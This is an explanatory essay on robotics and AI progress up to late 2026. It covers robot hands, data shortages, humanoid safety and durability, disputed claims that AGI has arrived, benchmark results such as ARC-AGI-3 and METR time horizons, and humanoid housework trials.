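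Touch sensors are also improving. *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (Pei, 2026), which surveys work up to November 2026, reports that a hand from Xiaomi has 1,500 of them. Robots may not need 17,000 sensors, since a hand in one study kept 93% of its performance when its sensors were cut from 92 to 21. Other results support Brooks's view that touch matters. In one system for collecting training data, adding fingertip touch sensing raised success by 25% on average.

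Two problems with touch sensors remain. Newman writes that some companies have fitted thousands of sensors into a fingertip, but that none of these sensors can withstand heavy use. Pei adds that manufacturers use so many types of sensor that data from one hand are hard to reuse on another. Both problems are good reasons to expect a long wait, but neither seems permanent. No known law of physics prevents a tough artificial skin, and manufacturers could agree on a standard.

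### The 100,000-year data gap

Goldberg (2025), in *Closing the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics*, compares the data behind chatbots with the data available for robots. He estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read or view everything used to train a large model of text and images. A rough calculation for text alone gives a similar figure. Suppose a model trains on 15 trillion tokens, each worth about three quarters of a word, and a person reads 240 words a minute without ever stopping. There are 525,600 minutes in a year, so the reading time is

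$$\frac{15 \times 10^{12} \times 0.75}{240 \times 525{,}600} \approx 89{,}000 \text{ years}$$

Robots need training data that pairs video with the motor commands that produced each movement, and the internet doesn't have it. People can make this data by repeatedly teleoperating a robot through a task such as folding a towel. In August 2025 the largest dataset of this kind held about one year of recordings, which many people and robots had taken just under a year to collect. At that pace, collecting as much data as chatbots are trained on would take 100,000 years.

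The pace could increase, though. If the total doubled every year, it would reach 100,000 years' worth of data in about 17 years. A fleet of 100,000 robots recording around the clock could collect that much in one year. The table compares Goldberg's figures with some from Pei and from *UniWAM* (2026), which describes a robot model trained on public datasets.

| Data | Length if played without a break |
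|---|---|
| Text and images behind a large model | About 100,000 years |
| All the video on YouTube | About 35,000 years |
| Largest collections from people wearing recording devices, according to press reports | More than 57 years (500,000 hours) |
| Ambi Robotics' package-sorting robots | 22 years |
| Everything used to train UniWAM, about half of it from human hands | 1.1 years (10,013 hours) |
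| Largest robot dataset in August 2025 | About 1 year |

Goldberg, a roboticist at UC Berkeley, discusses three other sources of data. One is simulation, which works well for robots that walk, fly or do backflips but is unreliable for handling objects. A robot's grip on a glass can depend on friction and on tiny deformations that nobody can measure well, and an error of less than a millimetre can make the robot drop it. Automation can increase the amount of simulated practice. *GenDexHand* (2025) describes a system that invents tasks for simulated hands without human help, and calls the potential supply virtually unlimited. But more practice doesn't make the simulated physics more accurate, and the resulting movements can still be jittery.

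Internet video shows people cooking and folding laundry, but recovering exact three-dimensional finger movements from it is very hard, and Goldberg doesn't expect a solution in the foreseeable future. Companies have partly avoided the problem by paying people to wear cameras and gloves while they work. Pei reports one experiment in which 10,000 hours of glove recordings were more useful than 2 million hours of web video. Counting years of data may therefore exaggerate the gap, because some kinds of data can be far more useful per hour than others.

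The last source is robots already doing useful work. Ambi Robotics, which Goldberg co-founded, collected its 22 years of data in four years while sorting over 100 million packages. Waymo's taxis also collect data as they drive. Goldberg wants companies to start with narrow jobs, use conventional engineering to make the robots reliable, and expand from there. According to The Robot Report, leading roboticists disagree heatedly about whether to rely on such engineering or on more data.

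General-purpose robots need broad experience to work, but nobody will deploy them widely until they do. Until then, companies have to pay people to produce the data, as Brooks notes in *Parallels between Generative AI and Humanoid Robots*. Goldberg isn't sure that investors will wait very long. If they gave up, progress could stall for a long time, but the recorded data would still be there for the next attempt. Goldberg accepts that current trends in AI will eventually produce general-purpose robots, but questions when.

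Humans are also evidence against a permanent data barrier. A teenager can clean a bathroom after less than 20 years of experience, most of it spent on other things. Evolution gave the teenager a head start that robots don't have, but clearly not every possible learner needs 100,000 years of recordings.

### What happens when a robot falls

Many of today's humanoids use powerful motors to counter every wobble. If the correction works, the legs return the extra energy to the ground within a few hundred milliseconds. If it fails, the robot falls with its metal limbs swinging. Brooks advises people to stay at least three metres away from a full-sized walking humanoid.

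He also warns that safe experiences with small robots are misleading. A robot twice as tall, wide and deep has eight times the volume, and so about eight times the mass if the materials are the same. Brooks concludes that it needs eight times as much energy. For a fall, the increase is even larger, because the robot's weight also drops from twice the height. If every length grows by a factor $s$, the energy of a fall is

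$$E = mgh \propto s^3 \times s = s^4$$

Here $m$ is the robot's mass, $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity and $h$ is how far its centre of mass falls. Doubling the robot's size therefore multiplies the energy by 16, and a 50% increase multiplies it by about 5.

One reader asked why the robot couldn't cut its power when it starts to fall. Brooks answered that by then the limbs are already moving fast, and the robot is still heavy. An emergency stop button has a similar problem, since cutting the power to a balancing machine can make it fall. Many makers build lighter robots, but Brooks points out that a light robot can't carry much or support an elderly person getting out of bed. *What “Safe Robot” Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) describes a scenario in which humanoids help in care homes in 2036, and argues that this will remain fiction unless robots become safe.

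But a falling person releases as much energy as a falling robot of the same weight, about 690 joules for a 70 kg body whose centre of mass drops by a metre. Families let adults walk near toddlers because adults rarely fall, have soft bodies and usually try to protect anyone they might fall on. Robot makers could work on all three. Brooks's forecast is also conditional, since he expects walking humanoids to remain unsafe "without new types of mechanical systems".

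In late 2025, a commenter who appeared to speak for Agility Robotics, which makes the humanoid Digit, called 24 months a conservative timeline for an industrial robot that could work safely outside a fenced area. Brooks told the commenter not to expect one that soon, and the deadline hasn't passed. Regulators could keep unsafe robots away from the public for a very long time, but a capable robot could still demonstrate its abilities in an empty flat.

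### Wear, repair and energy

A person who grasps things 2,000 times a day makes more than 40 million grasps in 60 years, usually with the same two hands, because skin and tendons repair themselves. Robot hands wear out far sooner, and Pei calls durability the first bottleneck to putting them to work. Companies that install them report that some popular models fail after about 50 grasps of a 5 kg object. The best are rated for 300,000 to 500,000 cycles, but a warehouse robot makes 8,000 to 10,000 grasps a day. Even if those ratings held under real loads, which Pei cautions is unproven, a hand would last one to two months.

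Replacing hands that often would be expensive. One hand with 20 independently driven joints costs about $16,000, and its maker claims it lasts 300,000 cycles. At that rate, each grasp costs about 5 cents, and one hand in a busy warehouse would cost over $500 a day, more than many warehouse workers earn. A $6,500 hand that lasted a million grasps would cost about $65 a day at the same pace. A similar hand with 22 driven joints already sells for roughly $6,500, but hands that last a million cycles under realistic loads are still a goal.

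The rest of the machine can last much longer. In late 2025, an Oregon factory retired one of Rethink's Sawyer robots, which had an arm but no legs, after 35,236 hours of operation. That is four years of continuous running, or nearly 20 years of full-time work for a person. Fingers are harder to make durable because they are small, have many moving parts and take most of the impacts. But a robot doesn't need to heal if a person or another robot can replace a finger in a few minutes. Designers have also built joints that dislocate before they break.

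Engineers also haven't matched muscle. The robot builder Will Jackson says in the Human Robot Interaction Podcast's *The New Humanoids* (2024) that no existing actuator has muscle's combination of power for its weight, speed, force and fine control. Batteries are also a weak point. Brooks wrote in January 2026 that humanoids ran for minutes rather than hours on a charge. A kilogram of body fat stores over 30 times as much energy as a kilogram of lithium battery, although muscles waste about three quarters of that energy and electric motors waste much less.

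The electricity to run a humanoid robot is cheap. A person eating 2,500 kilocalories a day uses about 2.9 kilowatt-hours. A robot drawing 500 watts around the clock would use 12, which costs roughly two dollars in many places. Carrying enough energy for a long job is harder, but a robot in a flat can recharge between jobs.

These limits could make "never" true if no combination of artificial parts could be strong, sensitive, durable and light at once. Newman notes that some robot hands match the human hand on one physical measure or another, but none comes close to matching it on all of them. Improving one feature often makes another worse, since extra sensors add more parts that can break and extra motors add weight. The existence proof doesn't settle this, since it covers only living hands. But the shortcomings of today's parts are only weak evidence that all future parts will fall short.

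### Cheaper machines of other shapes

Even if engineers could build a capable humanoid, customers might prefer something simpler. Warehouses already use suction cups to pick up parcels, and packaging companies have changed their materials to suit the cups. Brooks expects large markets for grippers designed specifically for fruit, clothing or small mechanical parts, and suggests that "the new dexterity may turn out to be special purpose." He thinks the human hand isn't the best tool for most tasks. According to a review of 125 papers cited by Pei, a human-like design doesn't help a robot move objects around within its hand.

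This argument could support "never" better than the others, because cheap alternatives might permanently reduce the incentive to build humanoids. Cars, for example, replaced horses without anyone first building a mechanical horse. Dettmers also questions the incentive, doubting that the remaining physical tasks are worth much money.

One reply is that specialised machines are expensive to set up. Boston Dynamics' *Trends in Robotics* describes the complicated work of fitting a robot to each new task, and argues for general-purpose hardware that customers could instruct by speech or demonstration. The company also admits that it may not yet have a good way to reach the 99.7% reliability that factory lines have today. At home, a specialised machine for every chore would take up too much space, and a dishwasher still needs someone to load it and put the plates away.

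The human shape has some practical advantages too. Newman notes that robots on wheels can carry more weight and are less likely to fall, but most can't climb stairs, step over clutter or lean into a cupboard. Human-like robots can also make better use of recordings of people. In the experiment that compared gloves with web video, the more human-like robot gained more from the same human data.

A weak market also wouldn't necessarily stop every attempt. Engineers built four-legged walking robots long after cars had replaced horses, once motors and computers had become cheap enough. A capable humanoid could arrive in the same way, as a side effect of work on other robots. Economics could make "never" true, but only if building even one stayed unattractive to every company, government, university and rich hobbyist for ever.

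### Which robots count as humanoid

Brooks puts dates on his forecasts, although he is sometimes cited in support of "never". In 2018 he predicted that dexterous robot hands would become generally available between 2030 and 2040. *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* shows that the later date still had "(I hope!)" next to it when he reviewed the prediction in July 2026. He also expects the dexterity of robots in actual use to remain "pathetic compared to human hands beyond 2036". But *Five new technology predictions for the next decade* states that its forecasts don't cover what happens after those ten years.

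Brooks's pessimism comes partly from watching how slowly technologies develop. *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* estimates that a new research idea takes 10 to 20 years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration, and sometimes much longer. Large-scale use can take decades more. Brooks notes that neural networks spent about 60 years in research and that people declared them dead many times. This history is a good reason to distrust a promise of household robots by 2030, but also a reason not to treat a long delay as permanent failure.

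Part of the disagreement is about the word "humanoid". Brooks expects many future robots called humanoids to have wheels instead of legs, one to three arms, and simple grippers or suction cups instead of fingers. He compares this to the term "flying car", which used to mean a car that could drive and fly but now often means an electric helicopter that can't drive.

These robots could still count as capable humanoids despite their new shapes, since a machine with a torso, two arms and a wheeled base is roughly human-shaped. But Brooks also expects them to take different forms for different specialised jobs, and a robot that can only stack boxes fails the test whatever its maker calls it. A wheeled robot that could do all the work in a flat but couldn't climb the stairs to the next one would be harder to classify. Someone who insists on legs could say that capable humanoid robots hadn't arrived,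 even though a machine was doing most of an adult's housework.

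## Whether AGI has already arrived

"Neither" is already false if AGI exists, and in September 2026 two prominent people in the industry suggested that it does. When OpenAI launched its model GPT-6 Astra, the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). Days later Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia supplies OpenAI with chips, wrote on social media that "AGI has arrived".

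Brockman was more cautious in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch. He said the model to cross most people's threshold for AGI might be Astra, the one before it or the one after it. He added that OpenAI had once expected a moment that everyone would recognise as the arrival of AGI, but nothing like that had happened. Sam Altman has called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term".

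### How Astra does on proposed tests

Neither Brockman nor Huang defined AGI or specified a test for it, as the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out. The society, which runs a research conference on AGI, published its assessment on 10 September. It compared Astra with tests that researchers had proposed over several decades. Alan Turing's imitation game requires a machine to pass for a person in conversation. Nils Nilsson's employment test requires it to do the jobs that people do for pay. The society found no test that researchers generally accept, and nobody had tried Astra on some of the abilities that the tests cover. The society had to rely on results from earlier GPT models for the imitation game.

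Astra's scores on ordinary benchmarks are uneven. It scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems; 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a set of desktop computer tasks; and 57.2% on the expert questions of Humanity's Last Exam, using tools. Judging whether Astra is AGI from these scores is hard, because a low score may only mean that the questions are hard for people too. Very few people could answer much of Humanity's Last Exam outside their own field.

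The AGI Society also warns against crediting one system with what several have done. Within days of the launch, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for moving fluids. A stronger internal model found the proof, and Astra only helped to formalise and verify it. This distinction matters a lot for the claim that Astra is AGI, but less for ruling out "neither", since a company could probably combine its models into one system that would count as well as any other.

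Gary Marcus replied to Huang by citing ten tasks he had proposed with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage. They include following the plot of a new film, writing legal briefs without inventing cases, writing a book of Pulitzer Prize quality with little human help, and translating mathematical proofs from ordinary language into a form a computer can check. Marcus and Brundage would regard success at eight of the ten as strong evidence that an AI's intelligence is general. AI has made obvious progress on translating proofs. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the company's new models formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. Whether a book deserves a Pulitzer is a matter of taste, so people could argue for years about whether an AI had completed that task.

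### ARC-AGI-3 and its two scores

Brockman emphasized Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3, a collection of small abstract games from the ARC Prize Foundation. Players get no instructions and must experiment to find out what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. The games require only basic concepts that people share, so knowing many facts helps little. The foundation tested about 500 members of the public, and people can solve every game. Its scoring accounts for the number of actions a player needs, because the foundation defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

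*GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark* (Buntz, 2026) reports that every leading model scored below 1% when the foundation launched the games. Astra scored either 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the software that connected it to the games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that Astra scored lower in the standard set-up, which is the same for every company's models, because it could carry forward only the notes it chose to write. In the other set-up, it also kept its hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and an OpenAI feature condensed long histories so that they still fitted.

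The detailed scores suggest that memory accounts for most of the gap. In the standard set-up, Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7%, depending on how much it was set to reason. When it kept its earlier reasoning, it scored at least 96.7% at every setting, including the one with no extra reasoning. So Astra could work out the games, but its notes often didn't preserve what it had worked out.

The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* attributes the higher score to OpenAI's software. That is only partly fair, because the software supplied no answers and people also remember what they were thinking a minute ago. But ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the standard set-up. This is also reasonable, since a competent person can usually resume a project from good notes after a month away.

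With its reasoning preserved, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful human player on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after machines could finish the games. Still, the foundation wrote that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". It had said before Astra existed that a perfect score would not prove a system was AGI. Much of life lacks the games' fixed rules and definite goals.

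Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, raised a similar objection in comments to Information Age. He said ARC-AGI-3 covers the ability to adapt to new problems but leaves out many other parts of intelligence. He was also confident that people could find trivial things an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. He gave no example, so this is a prediction rather than evidence, but looking for such tasks is a good way to test whether Astra is general. Failing at a whole kind of everyday thinking would count heavily against that, but a single silly mistake would matter little, since optical illusions fool people too.

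### Proofs of famous problems

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, limits how far the number of primes below a given number can differ from a standard estimate. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, describes the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The next day, independent mathematicians reported that several checking programs had confirmed it.

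This was the latest in a run of AI proofs. Six months earlier, OpenAI had announced that one of its models had settled a well-known conjecture of Paul Erdős about distances between points. The Navier–Stokes proof followed in September, and in October OpenAI released 706 significant results at once. Experienced forecasters had given only a 10% chance that another Millennium Prize Problem would be solved by the end of the year. The Riemann hypothesis is one of these problems, and the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of it might come in 2050.

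Leaked answers can't explain these results, which are strong evidence that machines can find long, original chains of reasoning. But people were still involved in the most famous proof. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) summarises an account in which Alpöge steered the search, starting in a simpler setting, and Claude supplied a crucial idea near the end. An AGI would also have to choose promising directions at least as well as people do.

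It is also unclear how far the skill extends beyond mathematics. Williams raises the possibility that models can solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. The computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997 couldn't do much else. Claude is much broader, since people also use it to write, program and analyse documents. But mathematics suits machines unusually well because a computer can check a proof, while a wedding plan is only tested at the wedding itself.

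### Long tasks and judgement

METR measures how long a task an AI model can manage. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure, called the 50% time horizon. METR's researchers timed skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and then gave the same tasks to AI models. A model that succeeds half the time at tasks that take people an hour has a time horizon of one hour. In simplified form, the curve that METR fits to the results is

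$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $t$ is the time a person needs for the task, $h$ is the model's time horizon, and $\beta$ determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

An AI model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete, measured by how long they take a person rather than how long the model runs. The longest was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, public models had reached up to 27 hours, or more than three working days, on new, harder tasks, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). These figures apply to tasks whose results can be checked, for example by testing whether a program works.

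A 50% chance of success is too low for most jobs. If $\beta$ were 1, a model with a horizon of 27 hours would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take just under 7 hours, and 99% of the time only on tasks that take about 16 minutes. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues that real work is harder still. He uses data that OpenAI and Google published about research inside their own companies, and finds far shorter horizons than on benchmarks. His figures imply that the models reached 80% success only on tasks of up to about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

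The benchmark figures in Naam's comparison are extrapolations from a different index, not METR's measurements, and critics replied that some of the companies' real tasks may have been impossible for anyone. But these problems probably don't explain the whole gap he found, because benchmark tasks have clear instructions and a definite end, which real research often lacks.

METR also found weaknesses in judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, reports that models tried to design new ways of evaluating AI, but METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model on millions of programming problems and reward it automatically for each correct answer, but they can't easily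 do that with research ideas, whose value may take years to become clear.

These failures count against the claim that AGI, in the sense used here, has already arrived, since choosing a research question and weighing an argument are intellectual tasks that people do. They are poor evidence that AGI will never arrive, because Kinniment and colleagues also found that models were improving at tasks that are hard to score.

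### Paid freelance work

The strongest evidence that AGI has not arrived comes from ordinary paid work. In *Remote Labor Index* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues gave AI agents real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis, and counted how often the result was at least as good as the work of the professional originally paid to do it. The best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for GPT-6 Astra.

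The model that Brockman and Huang had in mind fell short of the professional on nearly four projects in five, and the best model since then falls short on almost three in five. OpenAI's charter requires AGI to outperform people at most economically valuable work. Fable 5.2 doesn't yet match professionals on most freelance projects, even though these suit a machine fairly well, because a freelancer gets a written brief, works on a computer and sends back files. Many other jobs also depend on phone calls, long relationships with colleagues, and knowledge that nobody has written down.

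A second human professional might also score well below 100%, though, depending on how strictly the judges compared the work. If two equally good architects did the same project, each one's plans would be at least as good as the other's half the time or slightly more. An average adult would probably do worse than Fable 5.2, because most people can't produce an animation or a building plan at all. The index is good evidence that AI can't yet replace professionals, but weaker evidence that it is less general than a typical person.

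### The argument that current systems qualify

The academics Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued in Nature in February 2026, well before Astra, that AGI was already here. According to Erika Johnson's summary for the University of California, they think people hold machines to a standard that no human meets. No person knows everything, avoids all mistakes or has mastered every field, so they argue that general intelligence can't require any of these. They add that it doesn't have to resemble or surpass human thinking.

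Chen and colleagues then apply the kind of evidence that people use to judge one another. They describe three levels:

| Level | Typical evidence | Did AI meet it in February 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Turing test | Basic literacy and adequate conversation | Yes |
| Expert | Olympiad gold medals, PhD-level problems in several fields, competent practical and creative reasoning | Yes |
| Superhuman | Revolutionary scientific breakthroughs | No, but few people meet it either |

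In one study, people judged GPT-4.5 to be the human in 73% of Turing-test conversations, more often than they chose the actual humans. The proofs of late 2026 strengthen the case that AGI has already arrived, since some arguably belong at the highest level. Mathematicians have only begun to work through the Riemann proof, so it is too early to know whether it contains revolutionary ideas.

Philosophers raised several objections in the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*. Tim Maudlin wrote that a large enough table of stored answers could produce any conversation without being intelligent. That is a fair point about the word "intelligence", but AGI, as used here, depends on what a system can do. Such a table also couldn't have contained a proof that nobody had found.

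Will Conner raised an objection that is harder to answer, suggesting that general intelligence may require forming new goals in unfamiliar situations and pursuing them adaptively. Chen and colleagues reply that an oracle that answered every question correctly would be intelligent even if it never started anything itself. But people's intellectual tasks include running a project for a year and noticing when its original aim no longer makes sense, which a system that could only answer questions could not do.

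*Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post, objects that Chen and colleagues treat "general intelligence" and "AGI" as the same thing. The two terms differ because something can be generally intelligent without being able to do the full range of human tasks, as is true of most people. Comparing a model with an individual also leaves out the ability to learn. A typical adult can't do most jobs today but could learn many of them with a few months or years of practice, so a fair comparison would test whether a model can learn a new job after its developers have finished training it.

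A commenter on Daily Nous made the related point that children learn from far fewer examples than language models do. Chen and colleagues answer that a chess master who took ten years to reach a given level plays as well as one who took one year. This argument works for skills a model already has, but it doesn't help an employer whose business changes every few months.

Brockman told Stratechery that it doesn't matter whether a model learns by changing its internal settings or by writing things down, as long as it adapts. He said that notes had already taken models much further than seemed reasonable. He may be right, though the ARC-AGI-3 results are mixed. Notes alone raised Astra's score on games it had never seen from nothing to well over half marks, but they failed to preserve much of what it had worked out. Nobody has yet shown a model learning an unfamiliar profession over months, as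 a trainee does.

### Which definitions current systems meet

Rebecca Johnson, an AI evaluation expert at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that nobody can judge whether Astra is AGI without a stable definition. She asked which humans a system must be smarter than, and at what. Her complaint is justified when someone claims that AGI has arrived without defining it. But once someone picks a definition, the evidence often supports a fairly clear answer, as the table below shows.

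AGI in the sense used here has probably not arrived, because models still do worse than people at some kinds of judgement and at most freelance projects. A 20% chance that existing systems already qualify would cut the probability of "neither" by a fifth. The speed of progress could reduce it much more. A rise from 2.5% to 41.3% in just over a year is hard to reconcile with a tiny yearly chance of arrival, unless the remaining abilities are of a very different kind.

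| Definition of AGI | Has it arrived by December 2026? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Emerging AGI on the DeepMind scale | Yes | ChatGPT already qualified in 2023 |
| As general as an individual person (Chen and colleagues) | Yes, if learning on the job isn't required | Strong results in many fields |
| Competent AGI on the DeepMind scale | Nearly | At or above skilled level in mathematics and much programming, below it on most freelance projects |
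| Full range of intellectual tasks at about human level, the sense used here | Not yet | Weaker judgement, and no proof of learning a profession over months |
| Well-educated adult on all ten abilities (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Not on the scores they published | GPT-5 scored 57%, with zero for long-term memory storage |
| Any human skill, learned as efficiently as a person learns it (ARC Prize) | Not yet | Shown only on small games with fixed rules |
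| Outperforms people at most economically valuable work (OpenAI's charter) | Not yet | The best model matches professionals on 41.3% of freelance projects |
| "Generally smarter than humans" (OpenAI's looser wording) | Nobody can say | It doesn't specify which humans or which tasks |
| Better than the smartest humans at every cognitive skill | No | People still do better at some tasks |
| Includes physical work, such as cooking in any kitchen (Marcus) | No | It also needs a capable robot |

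## What humanoid robots can do now

By late 2026 a humanoid robot had run 100 metres faster than any person, but no robot could reliably do a load of laundry from start to finish. Manufacturers had shipped thousands of humanoids, and those used for paid work mostly did a few simple tasks, such as moving bins.

### Running and walking

At the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing, the robot Tiangong Ultra ran 100 metres in 8.64 seconds, according to The Conversation's *Humanoid robots can sprint and box* (2026). Usain Bolt's world record is 9.58 seconds. The Chinese manufacturer Unitree has shown a humanoid walking through snow at −47°C for several hours, as Rivière and Denain (2026) report in *Where Autonomy Works*, a survey for Epoch AI.

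Engineers can teach balance in simulation, which is fast and cheap. Figure, a Californian humanoid maker, describes in *Introducing Helix 02* how it trains the software that keeps its robots upright. It runs more than 200,000 simulated environments at once, varies their conditions, and transfers the result directly to real robots. Robots can also get around despite small errors. Rivière and Denain point out that a robot can be 10 centimetres off when it crosses a room, but not when it reaches for a glass.

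### How a vision-language-action model works

Many of the leading robots now use a vision-language-action model, or VLA, which takes camera images and a written instruction and produces movements. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, describe one from the startup Physical Intelligence. It works in a loop:

1. Up to four cameras, including one on each wrist, supply current images and some from the past few seconds. Sensors supply the position of each joint.
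2. A network with about 4 billion parameters, which Google had already trained on images and text, combines this information with an instruction such as "open the fridge door".
3. A smaller network, called the action expert, produces the next 50 movement commands, which last about a second on most of the robots.
4. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25 commands, and the loop starts again with new images.

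The action expert starts from random numbers and refines them in five steps into a movement. This lets it produce one of several good movements instead of their average. If half the demonstrators picked up a mug from the left and half from the right, the average of their movements would run into the mug.

The model learns mainly by imitating recordings of teleoperated robots. Training adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ to maximise

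$$\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\left[\log \pi_\theta(a_{t:t+H} \mid o_{t-T:t}, C_t)\right]$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of recordings, $o_{t-T:t}$ is what the robot's sensors recorded up to time $t$, $C_t$ is the instruction and other context, and $a_{t:t+H}$ is the series of commands that came next. The model should give a high probability to whatever the demonstrator did next.

A model trained this way also copies clumsy demonstrations. To avoid this, Physical Intelligence labels its recordings with their speed, a quality score from 1 to 5 and any mistakes. When the robot is working, the software prompts the model for a fast performance with a quality of 5 and no mistakes. The company can therefore train on failed attempts instead of throwing them away.

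### What π0.7 did without training

Physical Intelligence tested π0.7 on tasks for which it had deliberately collected no demonstrations. The best known is loading a sweet potato into an air fryer. Given only that instruction, the robot did only part of the task, after a few false starts, according to Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026). It did much better when a person talked it through each step, with instructions such as "pick up the sweet potato" and "open the air fryer".

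A second model, trained on the coaching sessions, then gave the step-by-step instructions, and the robot did roughly as well as it had with a human coach. Nobody had to teleoperate the arms at any point, so teaching new chores by coaching could take much less work than recording demonstrations.

In BusinessGhana's *Physical Intelligence a hot robotics startup*, a researcher named Shi describes an early air fryer experiment with a 5% success rate. After the team spent about half an hour refining the wording of the instructions, the rate rose to 95%. This suggests that the model had more skill than the first test revealed, but also that a success rate can depend on how much effort testers put into the wording, and most users wouldn't spend half an hour on that.

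It is also unclear how new the task was. The company searched its training data and found two recordings of a robot closing an air fryer, plus some from DROID, a public dataset. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* notes that the DROID video shows a robot arm opening an air fryer drawer and putting a bottle inside, which is very close to the sweet potato task. Ai and colleagues concede that with so much data they can't be certain which tasks are new, but argue that generalisation means recombining familiar pieces. That is a reasonable answer for common chores, which will usually resemble something in a large dataset, but it is less reassuring about rare situations, such as a burst pipe.

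In a more convincing experiment, π0.7 folded T-shirts with a pair of heavy industrial arms, although all its folding data came from other robots, mostly much smaller ones. It succeeded 80% of the time. Ten expert operators, averaging 375 hours of teleoperation experience, succeeded 80.6% of the time at the same task with the same arms. They had never folded a shirt with those arms either, and each made only three attempts, so they would probably have improved with practice. Still, the result suggests that the arms and their controls caused many of the failures, since experienced people did no better.

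π0.7's success rate was often above 90% on familiar tasks, and 60–80% on unfamiliar tasks or familiar tasks with an unfamiliar robot. In four kitchens and two bedrooms that weren't in its training data, it followed sequences of three to six instructions far more successfully than the company's earlier models. All the robots were arms with two-finger grippers on fixed or wheeled bases, so these tests don't show whether a humanoid could do the same things while balancing on two legs.

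Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics models have a similar weakness with unfamiliar tasks. Rivière and Denain report that Gemini Robotics 1.5 plugged power, USB and network cables into the front panel of a computer and unplugged them. But as of February 2026, no robot had attempted the harder job of connecting the cables inside a PC case, where there is little room to move or see.

### Thirty unfamiliar homes

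The best published test of a humanoid doing housework was in September 2026. Figure rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and sent in its Figure 03 robot, controlled by a new model called Helix 2.5. The robot had to pick up 13 to 15 toys, fold towels into a basket, or make a bed. *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*, from the Chinese outlet 腾讯科技, describes the rules. Figure collected no data in these homes beforehand, and checked that the toys, towels and bedding hadn't appeared in the data it used to teach the chores. A trial counted as a success only if the robot finished the whole chore without a safety intervention by a person.

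Figure's robot succeeded in 237 of 420 trials (56%) in a blind evaluation, according to 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026). A version without pretraining on Figure's recordings of human behaviour succeeded in 9%, according to Salvador's *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (2026).

These are strict rules, and making a stranger's bed is much closer to the month-in-a-flat test than running a race. But Figure ran the trials itself, and it had trained the robot on all three chores in other places. The results therefore show that the robot can do chores it was trained on in homes it hasn't seen, but they don't show whether it can do new chores. If each chore independently had a 56% chance of success, the robot would complete all three in a given home only about 18% of the time. It was also slow, taking over five minutes to fold four towels in one video, according to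 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务* (2026).

The jump from 9% to 56% probably exaggerates how much the human recordings would add to the usual method. The weaker version started from random parameters, while many companies start from a model already trained on images and text, as Figure did with its previous model, Helix 02. A better comparison is with Helix 02, which needed data from the place where it would work. With half as much task data, Helix 2.5 did as well in 30 new homes as Helix 02 had in one familiar place. This is substantial progress towards robots that work in places nobody has prepared.

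### What independent assessments found

Demonstration videos are much weaker evidence than a test like this. Newman notes that a video may show the one success in 100 attempts, in a scene arranged to avoid anything difficult, and that editing can make a robot look faster and more reliable than it is. Rivière and Denain therefore looked for evidence of reliability, speed and transfer (the ability to cope with objects and places a robot hasn't trained on). They rated the best robot for each task, whatever its shape.

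| Task | Stage in February 2026 | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Picking varied items in a warehouse | In commercial use | Over 99% reliable, according to interviews with roboticists |
| Folding basic laundry | Works in the lab | 95% success on T-shirts and shorts, 75% on harder items such as jeans |
| Tidying a bedroom | Works in the lab | Worked in new homes, but often not on the first try |
| Cleaning a kitchen after a meal | Serious limits in the lab | Robots had done parts of the job, but none had done all of it |
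| Taking out the rubbish | Serious limits in the lab | No robot had taken a bag out of an indoor bin or closed it |
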